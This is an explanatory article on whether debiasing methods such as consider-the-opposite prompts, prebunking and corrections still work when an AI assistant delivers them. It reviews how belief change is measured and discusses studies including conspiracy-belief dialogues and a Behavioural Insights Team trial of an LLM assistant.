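# Which debiasing interventions still work when an AI assistant delivers them

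## Biases, false beliefs and how an intervention's effect is measured

Debiasing is any deliberate attempt to reduce a systematic error in human judgment. For decades, psychologists have tried to do this mostly with written instructions, classroom training, games and short corrective texts. More recently, some have used large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that a short argument with an LLM lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, a figure unchanged in Costello and colleagues' corrected data release of September 2026. Whether the older methods also work when an AI delivers them is a separate question, and answering it requires some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

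### Errors of judgment and false beliefs

A bias is a way of judging that pushes answers in a predictable direction. Anchoring is a standard example. People who are first asked whether a flat is worth more or less than 200,000 euros tend to estimate its value closer to 200,000 than they would if they had never heard the number. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) argue that this happens because the number makes facts that fit it easier to recall. Confirmation bias affects hypotheses in a similar way. People remember evidence for what they already think and hold on to it after someone has discredited it. Greenwald and three co-authors (1986) write that first hypotheses therefore have "a decided advantage in the judgment process".

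A false belief is a mistake about the world, however someone came to hold it. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, asked Americans about the claim that Marmite, the British yeast spread, is mostly meat. Someone could believe that without any bias, because a friend said so and it tastes meaty. An estimate biased by anchoring can also turn out right by luck. Correcting a false belief therefore requires the relevant facts, such as what Marmite contains, and doing so does not reduce bias. That requires better habits of weighing evidence, which do not supply the missing facts.

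Biases and false beliefs often occur together, since confirmation bias helps false beliefs persist. Conspiracy theories, for example, explain important events as secret and malevolent plots by powerful people. Believers often know a great deal about the subject, but much of it is wrong or misread. "Debiasing" here covers work on both kinds of error.

### Three kinds of intervention

A consider-the-opposite prompt is a request to think of reasons why one's current judgment might be wrong. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, followed Francis Bacon in attributing several biases to a failure to consider possibilities at odds with what one currently believes. Asking people to consider those possibilities should then reduce the bias. For anchoring, this means listing reasons why the anchor number is inappropriate. The prompt supplies no facts, so people have to think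 of the reasons themselves.

Prebunking, also called inoculation by analogy with vaccines, warns people about a false claim or manipulation technique and refutes it before they encounter it. It is often a short video about a trick such as the false dichotomy, or a game such as *Bad News*, which is meant to prepare players for fake news.

Correction, or debunking, comes after someone has encountered or accepted a false claim. Swire-Thompson and colleagues wrote typical corrections of about 60 words each. Each one repeated the claim, said it was false, and explained why in two or three sentences with a reputable source.

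### What an AI assistant changes

Costello and colleagues suspected that corrections of conspiracy theories had done so poorly because they gave everyone the same text. Two people may believe the same theory on quite different evidence, which a fixed text doesn't address. In their study, each participant first wrote down a theory and their reasons for believing it. The software passed those reasons to the LLM, which tried to answer them. This kind of exchange is called an AI dialogue, and the belief it challenges is called the focal belief.

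This kind of tailoring requires broad knowledge, because nobody can predict which theory the next participant will name. A human expert on the moon landings may know little about vaccines. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* that an LLM can quickly write a rebuttal on any such topic, which is slow and difficult even for experienced human debunkers. An LLM also does not tire or lose its temper when a participant keeps objecting, and one program can hold thousands of conversations at once, while a human campaign needs a trained person for each.

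The remaining difference is that the source is a machine, which could help or hurt. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reviews research in which some people credit AI with being more neutral than a human opponent, while others judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's. An experiment that compares an AI dialogue with no dialogue changes all of these factors at once, so it cannot show which of them produced a large effect.

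### Backfire and reactance

Attempts to change minds raise two concerns that people often confuse, backfire effects and reactance. A backfire effect is an outcome in which a correction leaves people more convinced of the false claim than they would have been without it. Reactance is a state of mind, the anger and counterarguing that people experience when they feel that someone is trying to limit their freedom to decide. *When Visual Communication Backfires* treats attempted persuasion as a threat to that freedom. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* includes the freedom to avoid committing to any position, as well as the freedom to act.

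Reactance can lead to backfire. People who feel pushed may disparage the source or argue back, and according to *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?* they sometimes come to like the forbidden thing more. But an annoyed participant's belief in a false claim can still fall from 80 to 75 on a scale, which is reactance without backfire. Backfire could also occur in someone who is calm. One theory is that repeating a false claim to deny it makes the claim more familiar, and familiar statements feel truer. Researchers can ask people whether they feel angry, but to establish backfire they need a comparison with people who received no correction.

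### Measuring a change in belief

Suppose 200 people each name a conspiracy theory they believe and rate it on the scale that Costello and colleagues use, from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). Researchers randomly assign 100 of them to argue with an AI about that theory. The other 100 have a control conversation with the same AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats versus dogs. Everyone then rates their theory again. The numbers below are invented.

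| | AI dialogue | Control conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean belief before | 80 | 80 |
| Mean belief after | 64 | 76 |
| Change in points | −16 | −4 |
| Percentage reduction | 20% | 5% |
| People below 50 afterwards | 25 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

Belief fell by 16 points among people who argued with the AI and by 4 points in the control group, who talked about cats, so the argument itself accounts for only 12 points. This difference between the two groups' changes is the number to look for in any study. Researchers usually estimate it with a regression that adjusts for each person's first rating.

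The percentage reduction is the change divided by the starting level, so a fall of 16 points from 80 is a 20% reduction. It is easy to understand, but reports often inflate it by quoting the treated group's figure without subtracting the control group's 5%. It also depends on the starting level, so a 12-point fall is a 15% reduction for a group that starts at 80 and a 20% reduction for one that starts at 60.

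Cohen's d divides the difference between the groups by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around their mean. This allows comparison between studies that used different scales. If the groups differ by 12 points and the standard deviation before the conversation is 15, then d = 12/15 = 0.8. Ratings spread out after the conversation because some people change their minds a lot and others hardly at all. If the standard deviation rises to 25, an analyst who averages the two standard deviations divides by 20 and gets d = 0.6 from the same data.

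In *Just the Facts*, only people who rated their theory at 50 or higher counted as believers, so the first ratings all fell in the upper half of the scale. In the main treatment group of its first experiment, the standard deviation was 15.6 before the dialogue and 24.6 after it. Dividing the change in belief by the smaller, earlier figure gives a larger d. The question's wording can also affect d. In an experiment that Costello and colleagues ran after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, belief in the theory that participants had put in their own words fell by 6.95 points more than in the control group, and belief in a general statement about a cover-up fell by 6.96 points more. But d was 0.38 for the first and 0.27 for the second, because answers to the general statement varied more to begin with.

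So comparisons of d across literatures call for some caution. As a rough benchmark, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found an average effect of 0.26 for classroom training, using a measure closely related to d. The outcome was how often students committed a bias, which is quite different from confidence in a conspiracy theory.

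The last row of the table counts people who crossed the midpoint, from thinking the theory more likely true than false to the reverse. The dialogue group had 23 more of them per hundred than the control group. Readers like this measure because it sounds like "stopped believing", but it ignores how far people moved. It counts someone who slips from 51 to 49 but not someone who drops from 100 to 55.

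These figures also all depend on the comparison group. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) separates two questions that a single correction experiment can answer, whether a correction reduces belief and whether the misinformation still has an influence afterwards. Suppose people who never heard a false claim rate it at 20, people who heard it rate it at 50, and people who heard it and then read a correction rate it at 30. The correction lowered belief by 20 points compared with the group that heard only the claim, but belief is still 10 points higher than in the group that never heard it. Researchers could accurately report the same data as evidence that corrections work or that misinformation still affects belief after a correction.

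### Why strong believers drift back toward the middle

The control group's average in the example fell by 4 points because of regression to the mean, although nobody challenged its members. A rating combines a person's settled opinion with temporary noise, such as a mood, a carelessly placed slider or a video watched the night before. Someone whose settled opinion is 45 might answer 55 on one day and 35 on another, and with a cutoff of 50 would enter the study only on the first day. A cutoff therefore tends to select people whose ratings were raised by noise that day. The noise has no reason to raise their next ratings too, so the average falls.

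If the spread of ratings stays about the same, the expected second rating is

expected second rating = m + r × (x − m)

where m is the average in the whole population, x is the first average of the people who got in, and r is the test-retest reliability, meaning the correlation between two ratings when nothing happens in between. With m = 40, x = 80 and r = 0.9, the answer is 76, which is the control group's 4-point fall. With a sloppier question and r = 0.7 it is 68. A completely useless intervention would then seem to have removed 12 points of belief.

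A control group corrects for regression to the mean because random assignment gives both groups the same noise on average, and subtracting the control group's change from the treatment group's removes it. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, ratings fell by 1.4 points in the control group and 14.6 in the main treatment group, so regression to the mean explains very little of the treatment group's drop. The two ratings were only minutes apart, which presumably helped keep the regression small.

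The same noise can look like backfire. People who happen to give a claim a low first rating will tend to rate it higher the second time, so if they read a correction in between, the correction appears to have strengthened their belief. For this reason, Swire-Thompson and colleagues had about half of their participants rate the same claims twice, three weeks apart, without any corrections.

### Telling true from false, or just doubting more

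A person who doubts everything will hold few false beliefs, and few true ones. What one would like an intervention to improve is discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Measuring it requires both kinds of claim. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, borrow the tools from research on perception, where psychologists ask how well people can pick out a signal from noise. Suppose someone judges 100 true items and 100 false ones (invented numbers again):

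| | Judges it true | Judges it false |
|---|---|---|
| True item | Hit (70) | Miss (30) |
| False item | False alarm (30) | Correct rejection (70) |

Two quantities summarise the table. With H as the proportion of hits among true items and F as the proportion of false alarms among false items,

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.7 becomes 0.52 and 0.85 becomes 1.04. Sensitivity (not the same as Cohen's d) measures discernment, which is how far apart true and false items lie in the person's mind. Response bias, c, is how true an item must seem before the person believes it, and a positive c means the person leans toward doubt.

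| | True items believed | False items believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 | 30 | 1.05 | 0 |
| After becoming more doubtful | 50 | 15 | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| After learning to sort better | 85 | 15 | 2.07 | 0 |

Both interventions halve the number of false items believed. An experimenter who tested only false items would judge them equally successful, even though one of them taught the person nothing and made them stop believing 20 true items. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) make this criticism of several misinformation studies in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*.

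Higham and colleagues also object to a common fix, subtracting the average rating of false items from that of true ones, because the result depends on how people use the scale. When Higham moved from a Canadian university to a British one, he had to lower his average essay mark from about 70% to about 62%, although his opinion of the essays had not changed. In a model of a seven-point scale, Higham and colleagues held discernment fixed and varied only where people placed the boundaries between scale points. The gap between true and false items was 1.00 when people used the whole scale and 2.18 when they mostly chose the extremes. They prefer to measure the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. This measure depends only on the order of the ratings.

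People do not seem to be generally gullible about news, which makes extra doubt more of a concern. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that people separate true from false news fairly well (d = 1.12), but that their errors lean somewhat toward rejecting true items (d = 0.32). Interventions can add to that error. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* reports that viewers became worse at recognising that harmless content contained no manipulation after watching some prebunking videos. The study calls this "backfire", though becoming more suspicious in general is a different failure from believing the corrected claim more strongly.

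*Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes both sensitivity and general doubt from myside bias, the tendency to accept whatever suits one's own views. A person could become more doubtful only about the other political side's claims, and an overall average might not show this.

An AI dialogue experiment that measures one belief per person, nearly always a false one, provides data for only the bottom row of the four-cell table. Even a large drop in belief ratings can't by itself show whether people got better at telling true claims from false ones or became more doubtful in general.

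### Retention

Retention is the share of the immediate effect that remains at a later follow-up:

retention = (treated change − control change at follow-up) / (treated change − control change immediately afterwards)

Both changes are measured from the rating before the conversation. In the invented example, the immediate effect was 12 points. Suppose that two months later the dialogue group is at 66 and the control group at 74. The remaining effect is 14 − 6 = 8 points, and retention is 8/12, or 67%. Leaving out the control group would give 14/16, or 88%, because it would count the continued drift seen in the control group as lasting persuasion.

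Retention, the share of an initial effect that remains later, is a ratio of two noisy estimates, so it can look more precise than it is. An article on fact-checks during the 2020 US election originally reported retention of 66% after one week and 50% after more than two. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* lowers these figures to 48.9% and 34.3%. The 95% confidence interval for retention after more than two weeks runs from −7% to 76%, which is compatible with anything from none of the effect remaining to most of it.

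## Asking people to consider the opposite

A consider-the-opposite prompt is easy for an AI assistant to deliver, because the person with the bias does the reasoning. The assistant can ask the user why their view might be wrong, or answer that question itself. Paper-based experiments, most of them much older than LLMs, give some reason to expect the two approaches to have different results.

### What the prompt does on paper

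In 1984, Lord and colleagues tested the idea on how people take in new evidence about a social issue such as the death penalty and how they test a first impression of someone's personality. They either told participants explicitly to consider the opposite or changed the materials so that the opposite possibility stood out. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible, which suggests that people had been willing to be fair but hadn't known how. By changing the materials, the experimenters did some of the thinking that the instruction leaves to the participant.

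Anchoring is a harder test, since warnings about it do little. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) tried the prompt on 60 German car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter brought a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to their workplace and asked what it was worth, telling some that he had thought of about 2,800 marks and others about 5,000. Half of the experts also heard that a friend considered the figure too low (for the low anchor) or too high (for the high one), and were asked for arguments against the figure. The high anchor raised the average valuation by 1,043 marks relative to the low one among experts who weren't asked this question, and by 347 marks among those who were. Each group had only 15 experts, so the size of the reduction is quite uncertain.

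Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, in *Designing to Debias* (2020), ran a much larger version online with 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom. Participants set a maximum number of days for answering a citizen's email and rated an employee's performance, each time after seeing a high or low number. The prompt asked for two reasons why that number was inappropriate, and participants could not continue without answering.

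| Judgment | Gap between high and low anchor, no prompt | Gap with prompt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the car (marks) | 1,043 | 347 | 67% |
| Days to answer an email | 20.0 | 13.8 | 31% |
| Performance rating (0–100) | 18.6 | 9.8 | 47% |

The prompt weakens anchoring without removing it, and the larger study found smaller reductions. Participants in both studies also had a hint that people rarely get in ordinary life. They learned from the question whether the anchor was too high or too low, and only had to say why.

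A second experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues raises doubt about whether the prompt reduces anchoring. They told 31 students that the anchors, 20% and 80%, came from something like a wheel of fortune. They then asked for the chance that Chancellor Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated to run in it. Before answering, some students listed three arguments for these outcomes, some listed three against, and some listed none. Arguments in favour raised the estimates and arguments against lowered them, whichever anchor the student had seen, but the gap between high-anchor and low-anchor estimates did not change significantly.

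On this evidence, the prompt pushes an estimate in the direction of the arguments, and reduces bias when that direction is away from the anchor. It can also push too far. Students who argued against the high anchor gave lower estimates than students who argued against the low one (−0.26 and 0.12 in standardised units), the reverse of the usual order. With ten students in each of these groups, that could easily be chance. But Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge in a note that someone who corrects for an influence that was never there may make an accurate judgment worse.

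### Whether it has to be the opposite

Thinking of reasons for something makes it seem more likely. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, used this effect to find out what a counterargument has to contain. In their first study, 307 students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter. Some then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, others why they might make worse ones, and others why risk-taking might make no difference. The case histories did not favor any of these explanations. Students then rated the relationship between risk-taking and firefighting performance from 1 (strongly negative) to 13 (strongly positive). Those who had explained a positive relationship averaged 10.1, those who had explained a negative one averaged 5.9, and a control group that explained nothing averaged 8.2.

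Other students explained one relationship and then a different one. All six combinations brought the average back to between 8.2 and 8.9, including those in which the second explanation was that there was no relationship. "Positive, then none" did not come out higher than "negative, then none", as it should have if people were averaging the two explanations. They also didn't retreat to the midpoint of 7 out of confusion, and they were as confident as everyone else. Hirt and Markman conclude that explaining a second possibility reminds people that there are others, which they then consider for themselves. In their second study, even explaining a different version of the same outcome was enough.

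The third study found a limit. In it, 115 baseball fans estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would win their division in 1993.

| What the fans explained | Estimated chance of an Expos win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team of their choice | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

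Fans who tried to explain how the Florida Marlins, a new team that nobody expected to win, might do so remained almost as sure of the Expos as before. An alternative therefore has to seem plausible to the person considering it, and a well-informed assistant might help with that. However, the bias in these studies was only minutes old. The experimenters had created it by asking for the first explanation, and undoing it is presumably easier than weakening a belief that someone has defended for years.

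### When the reasons run out

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that listing ten counterarguments helped less than listing only a few against hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been predictable once one knows it. Students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some learned that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had, and they then listed ways the other side could have won. In the second experiment, 79 students estimated how likely the reported result would have seemed beforehand.

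| Condition | Judged chance of the reported result |
|---|---|
| No result given | 48% |
| Result given, no thoughts listed | 58% |
| Result given, 2 thoughts requested | 54% |
| Result given, 10 thoughts requested | 68% |

Asking for ten thoughts doubled the hindsight bias, from 10 points to 20. Students in that group managed about nine on average and found the task hard. Sanna and colleagues attribute the increase to ease of retrieval, the idea that people consider how hard it is to find reasons as well as the reasons themselves. Someone who struggles to think of a tenth way for the Gurkhas to win would then infer that there can't be many. A follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (Sanna and Schwarz, 2003), fits this explanation. Listing twelve alternatives to the result of a football game or the 2000 US presidential election increased hindsight bias, except among people who blamed the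 difficulty on their own ignorance of the subject.

Nagtegaal and colleagues cite the 2002 experiments as showing that asking for two reasons reduces hindsight bias, and they asked for two partly on that basis. But the drop from 58% to 54% in those experiments was not statistically significant. The data suggest that ten reasons are too many, but they provide little evidence that two help.

Even the harm from asking for ten is in doubt, because the evidence for ease-of-retrieval effects in general has weakened. In the classic 1991 demonstration, people rated themselves as less assertive after recalling twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour than after recalling six. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?*, a critical reanalysis on the blog Replication Index, describes two later failures to reproduce this result, one in a nationally representative sample of 1,323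 people and one in a preregistered study. A 2018 meta-analysis had estimated the average effect at about d = 0.4 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print successes. When the reanalysis gave large studies more weight and counted one main test per study, the estimate fell to roughly zero. Of the 128 published tests, 83% were significant, but a statistical model of their results implied that only about 8% of all tests ever run, including unpublished ones, would have been.

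According to the same post, Sanna retracted eight articles, including one on ease of retrieval that the post does not identify, so the ten-reasons result is best treated as unconfirmed. A simpler possible explanation for the result is that people who need ten reasons will include some weak ones, and a weak alternative may do as little as a Marlins victory did. The two explanations have different implications for an AI assistant, because someone who reads ten reasons written by an LLM doesn't have any difficulty finding them but can still notice that the last five are weak.

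### Present estimates

The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* covers 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The average difference is a Hedges' g of 0.825 (a measure similar to Cohen's d), and it stays large after corrections for publication bias. Anchoring is weaker, and sometimes absent, in studies that include a debiasing intervention or pay people for accuracy. The payment result somewhat revises the earlier view, stated by Mussweiler and colleagues in 2000, that rewards for accuracy had no effect.

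The evidence for training in general is broader and weaker. Swaryandini and colleagues found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants and calculated an average effect of 0.26 from 41 of them (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). They judged every trial to have an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods. The interventions varied a good deal, so 0.26 is not an estimate for the consider-the-opposite prompt alone. It does suggest what to expect when students learn about a bias and then take a test on it.

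Experts seem to benefit too, although the best recent study has a gap in its design. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) covers 118 master's students and 71 analysts, who were more than half of the people assessing national risks such as floods and pandemics for one European government. Both groups heard a 15-minute lecture on biases and worked through a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Confirmation bias fell in both groups, by about as much on questions about national risks as on general ones.

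Everyone received the training, however, so some of the improvement may come from having answered similar questions an hour earlier. Heerma van Voss and colleagues gave half of each group the two sets of questions in reverse order, so an easier second test can't explain the improvement, but practice still could. They also report that the people who were most biased at the start improved most, but regression to the mean would produce that pattern even without training.

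### Who asks, and who answers

An assistant can ask the user for reasons against their own judgment or supply those reasons itself. Asking is closer to the paper experiments. If the user says that the car is worth 5,000 marks, the assistant asks why that price might be wrong, and the user has to find the reasons. When the assistant supplies the reasons, the user reads them instead. An LLM that plays devil's advocate in a meeting does the same for a whole group, raising objections that no member has raised.

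The user can also ask the assistant "could you be wrong?", which prompts the LLM to produce objections to its previous answer. This checks for errors in the assistant's judgment rather than the user's, so it helps the user only if they were about to rely on that answer. The experiment on Kohl and Lafontaine suggests a risk. If asking for counterarguments shifts a judgment whether or not it was biased, the same question could lead the assistant, and the user with it, to abandon a correct answer.

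### The Behavioural Insights Team trial

The most direct comparison of asking with supplying comes from the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies behavioural science to public policy. For BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 adults in the UK and US worked through a series of short decisions in August 2025. BIT assigned them at random to one of four groups:

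- No LLM: participants decided alone.
- Click for LLM: they could open a chat with "Pip", an assistant that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and was free to give its best guess.
- Shown LLM: they had the same assistant but had to send it at least one message before answering.
- Reflective LLM: they also had to send a message, but Pip's instructions were to ask open questions instead of giving answers. One suggested question was "What if you looked at this from the opposite perspective?"

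Each task had two versions that differed in a detail that should not matter, or that matters less than people think. The bias is the gap between the answers to the two versions. The table gives these gaps, in percentage points for every task except anchoring. An asterisk marks a gap that differs significantly from the gap in the group without an LLM.

| Task | No LLM | Click | Shown | Reflective |
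|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | 10 | 18* | 30* | 17 |
| Sunk cost | 29 | 23 | 16* | 24 |
| Outcome bias | 32 | 26 | 10* | 25 |
| Anchoring (births per day) | 23,600 | 9,600* | 800* | 19,600 |
| Trolley problem | 71 | 66 | 67 | 56* |

**Decoy.** Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included the print edition. Half also saw a decoy, the print edition alone at the same high price, which is supposed to make the full package look like a bargain. Without an LLM, the decoy drew some people away from the cheap option but, contrary to earlier research, didn't increase the share who chose the package. With the Shown assistant, the shift away from the cheap option tripled. BIT found a possible reason in the advice Pip gave during user testing. When there was no decoy, Pip could mistake the expensive package for a pricing trick and steer people to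 the cheap option. When there was one, Pip could correctly point it out and then recommend the package as the most logical choice, making the same comparison that the decoy invites.

**Sunk cost.** A club had booked a hotel room for its meeting when a better room at the library became available for free. The money spent on the hotel was gone either way. Without an LLM, the share of people who kept the hotel was 29 points higher when the club had paid the full 300 pounds or dollars than when it had paid a deposit of 30. The gap fell to 16 points when the Shown assistant explained that the library was better regardless of past spending.

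The Reflective group's gap was also slightly smaller, at 24 points, but only because more people made the worse choice in the easy version. In BIT's regression table, people who had paid only the deposit were 7 points *more* likely to keep the hotel if they talked to the reflective assistant than if they had no LLM. Among people who had paid in full, there was almost no difference.

In the outcome bias scenario, a taxi driver chooses an airport route that makes 11% of drivers late over one that makes 15% late. For half of the participants, a truck then makes the passenger miss the flight. This outcome raised the share of participants who would take the worse route next time by 32 percentage points without an LLM, 25 with the reflective assistant and 10 with the Shown assistant.

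**Anchoring.** Participants said whether the number of babies born in the US each day was above or below an anchor of either 100 or 50,000, then estimated the number. Without an LLM, the high anchor raised the median estimate by almost 24,000. The Shown assistant nearly eliminated this effect (the remaining difference is about 800 births in the regression and 2,000 in BIT's chart), but it did so by in effect telling people the answer. After the low anchor, the median estimate was around 8,800 with the Shown assistant and about 600 without an LLM, while the correct figure is about 9,900. Reflective questions couldn't supply the answer, and the median in that group after the low anchor was even lower than without an LLM.

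In the trolley problem, most people approve of diverting a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five, but few approve of pushing a man off a bridge to stop it. The reflective assistant reduced this gap from 71 points to 56. This was the only one of the five tasks in which it had a significant effect on the gap. BIT suggests that reflection made people notice what the two cases have in common and answer more consistently. That may be right, but many philosophers think the cases do differ, as BIT acknowledges, so a smaller gap isn't obviously a sign of less bias.

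Participants then answered two more questions of the same type without AI, to test whether any effect of the assistant carried over. They said how likely they would be to go to a badly reviewed film, imagining either that they had already bought a non-refundable ticket or that they had not bought one yet. They also chose a gym membership from a list that included a decoy for half of them. The groups did not differ significantly on either question, so any effect of the assistant did not measurably carry over, even a few minutes later.

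Training can do better than this. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) found that people who had played a debiasing game later made better decisions in a case exercise outside the training, apparently because they focused less on finding confirming evidence. The game gave players personal feedback and repeated practice across several biases, whereas the median participant in the Shown and Reflective groups of BIT's trial spent under ten minutes on the entire survey.

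Dropout complicates all of these results. Pip took up to ten seconds to reply, and many people gave up waiting. In the group without an LLM, 94% finished, compared with 83% in the Click group, 70% in the Shown group and 65% in the Reflective group. If impatient people are more likely to leave and also more prone to bias, an assistant will seem to help simply because they left. BIT estimated how much this could distort the effects by discarding people with extreme answers from the groups that had kept more participants and recalculating. Under the worst assumptions, some effects shrank a great deal or changed direction.

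The comparison between the Shown and Reflective groups is less exposed to this problem, because similar numbers of people dropped out of each and their median completion times were within a second of each other. Supplying answers worked clearly better than asking questions on outcome bias and far better on anchoring, but the difference on sunk costs (16 against 24 points) is small enough to be chance.

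This still doesn't isolate the effect of the consider-the-opposite prompt. The reflective assistant asked about assumptions, priorities and past experience as well as opposite perspectives, and people could move on without writing down a counterargument, whereas the mechanics with the Opel had to answer the question. The Shown assistant could give both reasons and a recommendation, so some of its advantage may come from people who skipped the reasons and took the advice.

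### A chatbot that only asks

*Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) tested questions alone on much firmer opinions. It borrowed from street epistemology, in which a questioner asks people how they arrived at a belief and how reliable that process is, without arguing against the belief. The sample was 2,036 American adults. Most of them rated seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10, and the software picked the one they agreed with whose rating was closest to 8. They were then randomly assigned to chat with an LLM that asked for their reasons and then their doubts, to write down their reservations, or to write down their reasons for believing the theory. A quarter of the sample instead wrote down reservations about a harmless claim, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

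Belief fell significantly in all four groups, and the size of the fall did not differ significantly between any two, though the comparison closest to significance (p = .074) is compatible with a modest difference that the study was too small to detect. Belief did not fall significantly among people with the strongest general tendency to see conspiracies, or among those who said being accurate about the claim was extremely important to them. Meyer and colleagues suspect that people who gave this answer were really expressing confidence that the claim was true.

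The researchers read the overall result as evidence that reflection weakens beliefs, but they had no comparison group that rated a belief, did something unrelated and rated it again. Each person's belief was chosen for its high rating, which invites regression to the mean. For example, with an invented population average of 4 and a test-retest reliability of 0.8, people who first answer 8 would be expected to answer 7.2 the second time without any intervention. The actual fall from regression could be smaller, but the researchers can't measure it without a comparison group. Some participants may also have lowered their rating because the questions made it obvious what result the researchers wanted.

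The group that listed reasons *in favour* makes this worry more serious. In Hirt and Markman's experiments, explaining why something might be true made it seem considerably more likely, so we might have expected this group's belief to rise. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the illusion of explanatory depth is responsible, meaning that people overestimate how well they understand things and lose confidence when they try to spell them out. There is earlier evidence that asking people to explain a policy they favour makes their support more moderate, though the paper also cites three preregistered attempts that failed to replicate it closely. Either this illusion or regression to the mean, a purely statistical effect, could explain why all the groups moved in the same direction by similar amounts.

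Random assignment still makes the tasks comparable with one another, because regression should affect the three conspiracy groups equally. The chatbot had no detectable advantage over an empty text box. The fall in belief about food suggests that questions of this kind may lower confidence in their subject, whether the belief is true or false. The AI dialogues that argue with evidence, like those of Costello and colleagues, included a control conversation, so their effects do not face the same objection.

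### Writing a counterargument and reading one

Lord and colleagues' results with altered materials already suggested that people can benefit when someone else presents an opposing possibility. But reading a counterargument is a different intervention from writing one, because the two fail under different conditions.

People who have to come up with the reasons themselves can use only what they already know. On average, the car experts thought of 2.7 arguments against the high price, which was well above what they thought the car was worth, but only 1.3 against the low price, which was close to it. Their knowledge limited how much they argued against the low price, because it is hard to argue against a number that is about right. Relying on their own knowledge is a handicap when people know very little. For example, someone can't work out how many babies are born in the US each day just by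 thinking about it.

A reader has neither this limit nor the brake. An LLM can produce a respectable case against a good estimate as easily as against a bad one, and the reader may not know enough to tell whether the estimate was good. The quality of the result then depends on the assistant, as in the decoy task, where people followed advice that contradicted itself between the two versions of the question. Timing probably matters too. The car experts and BIT's participants met the question or the advice before committing to an answer, whereas the believers in conspiracy theories had just recorded theirs.

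An experiment could separate the effects of effort and content more cleanly by having one group write counterarguments, a second group read those same counterarguments, and a third group do neither. Any difference between the writers and the readers would then come from the effort of writing. The experiment would also show whether struggling to find ten reasons does harm that reading them does not. In BIT's trial, the content differed along with the effort, so the large advantage of the Shown assistant mostly reflects the information and recommendations the LLM provided. That is a good reason to let the assistant answer when a single decision depends on facts, but neither version left people measurably better at the next decision they made alone.

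## Prebunking people before they meet a false claim

A counterargument can also come before the claim it answers. Someone who has never heard a rumour has no opinion of it to defend, so a prebunk should meet less resistance than an argument with a convinced believer. But its author has to guess which claim, or at least which kind of claim, is coming. The experiments with AI test whether an AI can write an effective prebunk, and whether delivering it in conversation makes it more effective.

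### McGuire's inoculation model

The American psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. He worked with cultural truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone hears challenged, such as the benefits of brushing one's teeth. People are sure of these beliefs but have never practised defending them, much as a body that has grown up without germs has no antibodies. McGuire's remedy was a weak dose of the attack, in four steps:

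1. A warning tells people that someone may try to change their mind, which gives them a reason to prepare.
2. They meet a weakened argument against their belief, for example that daily brushing wears away tooth enamel.
3. They read or write a refutation of that argument.
4. Later, they meet the attack itself, a persuasive text that argues against the belief at full strength.

Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, describe the usual way of testing a prebunk. Participants rate how certain they are of a true claim before the treatment, after it, and again after an attack on the claim. The prebunk works if the attack lowers their certainty less than it does for people who had no preparation. In McGuire's experiments, inoculation also protected people better than reading arguments in favour of their belief did. Supporting arguments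 supply facts, but they don't warn people or show them how to answer an objection. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains put the average effect of inoculation at d = 0.43.

### Claims, techniques and who writes the refutation

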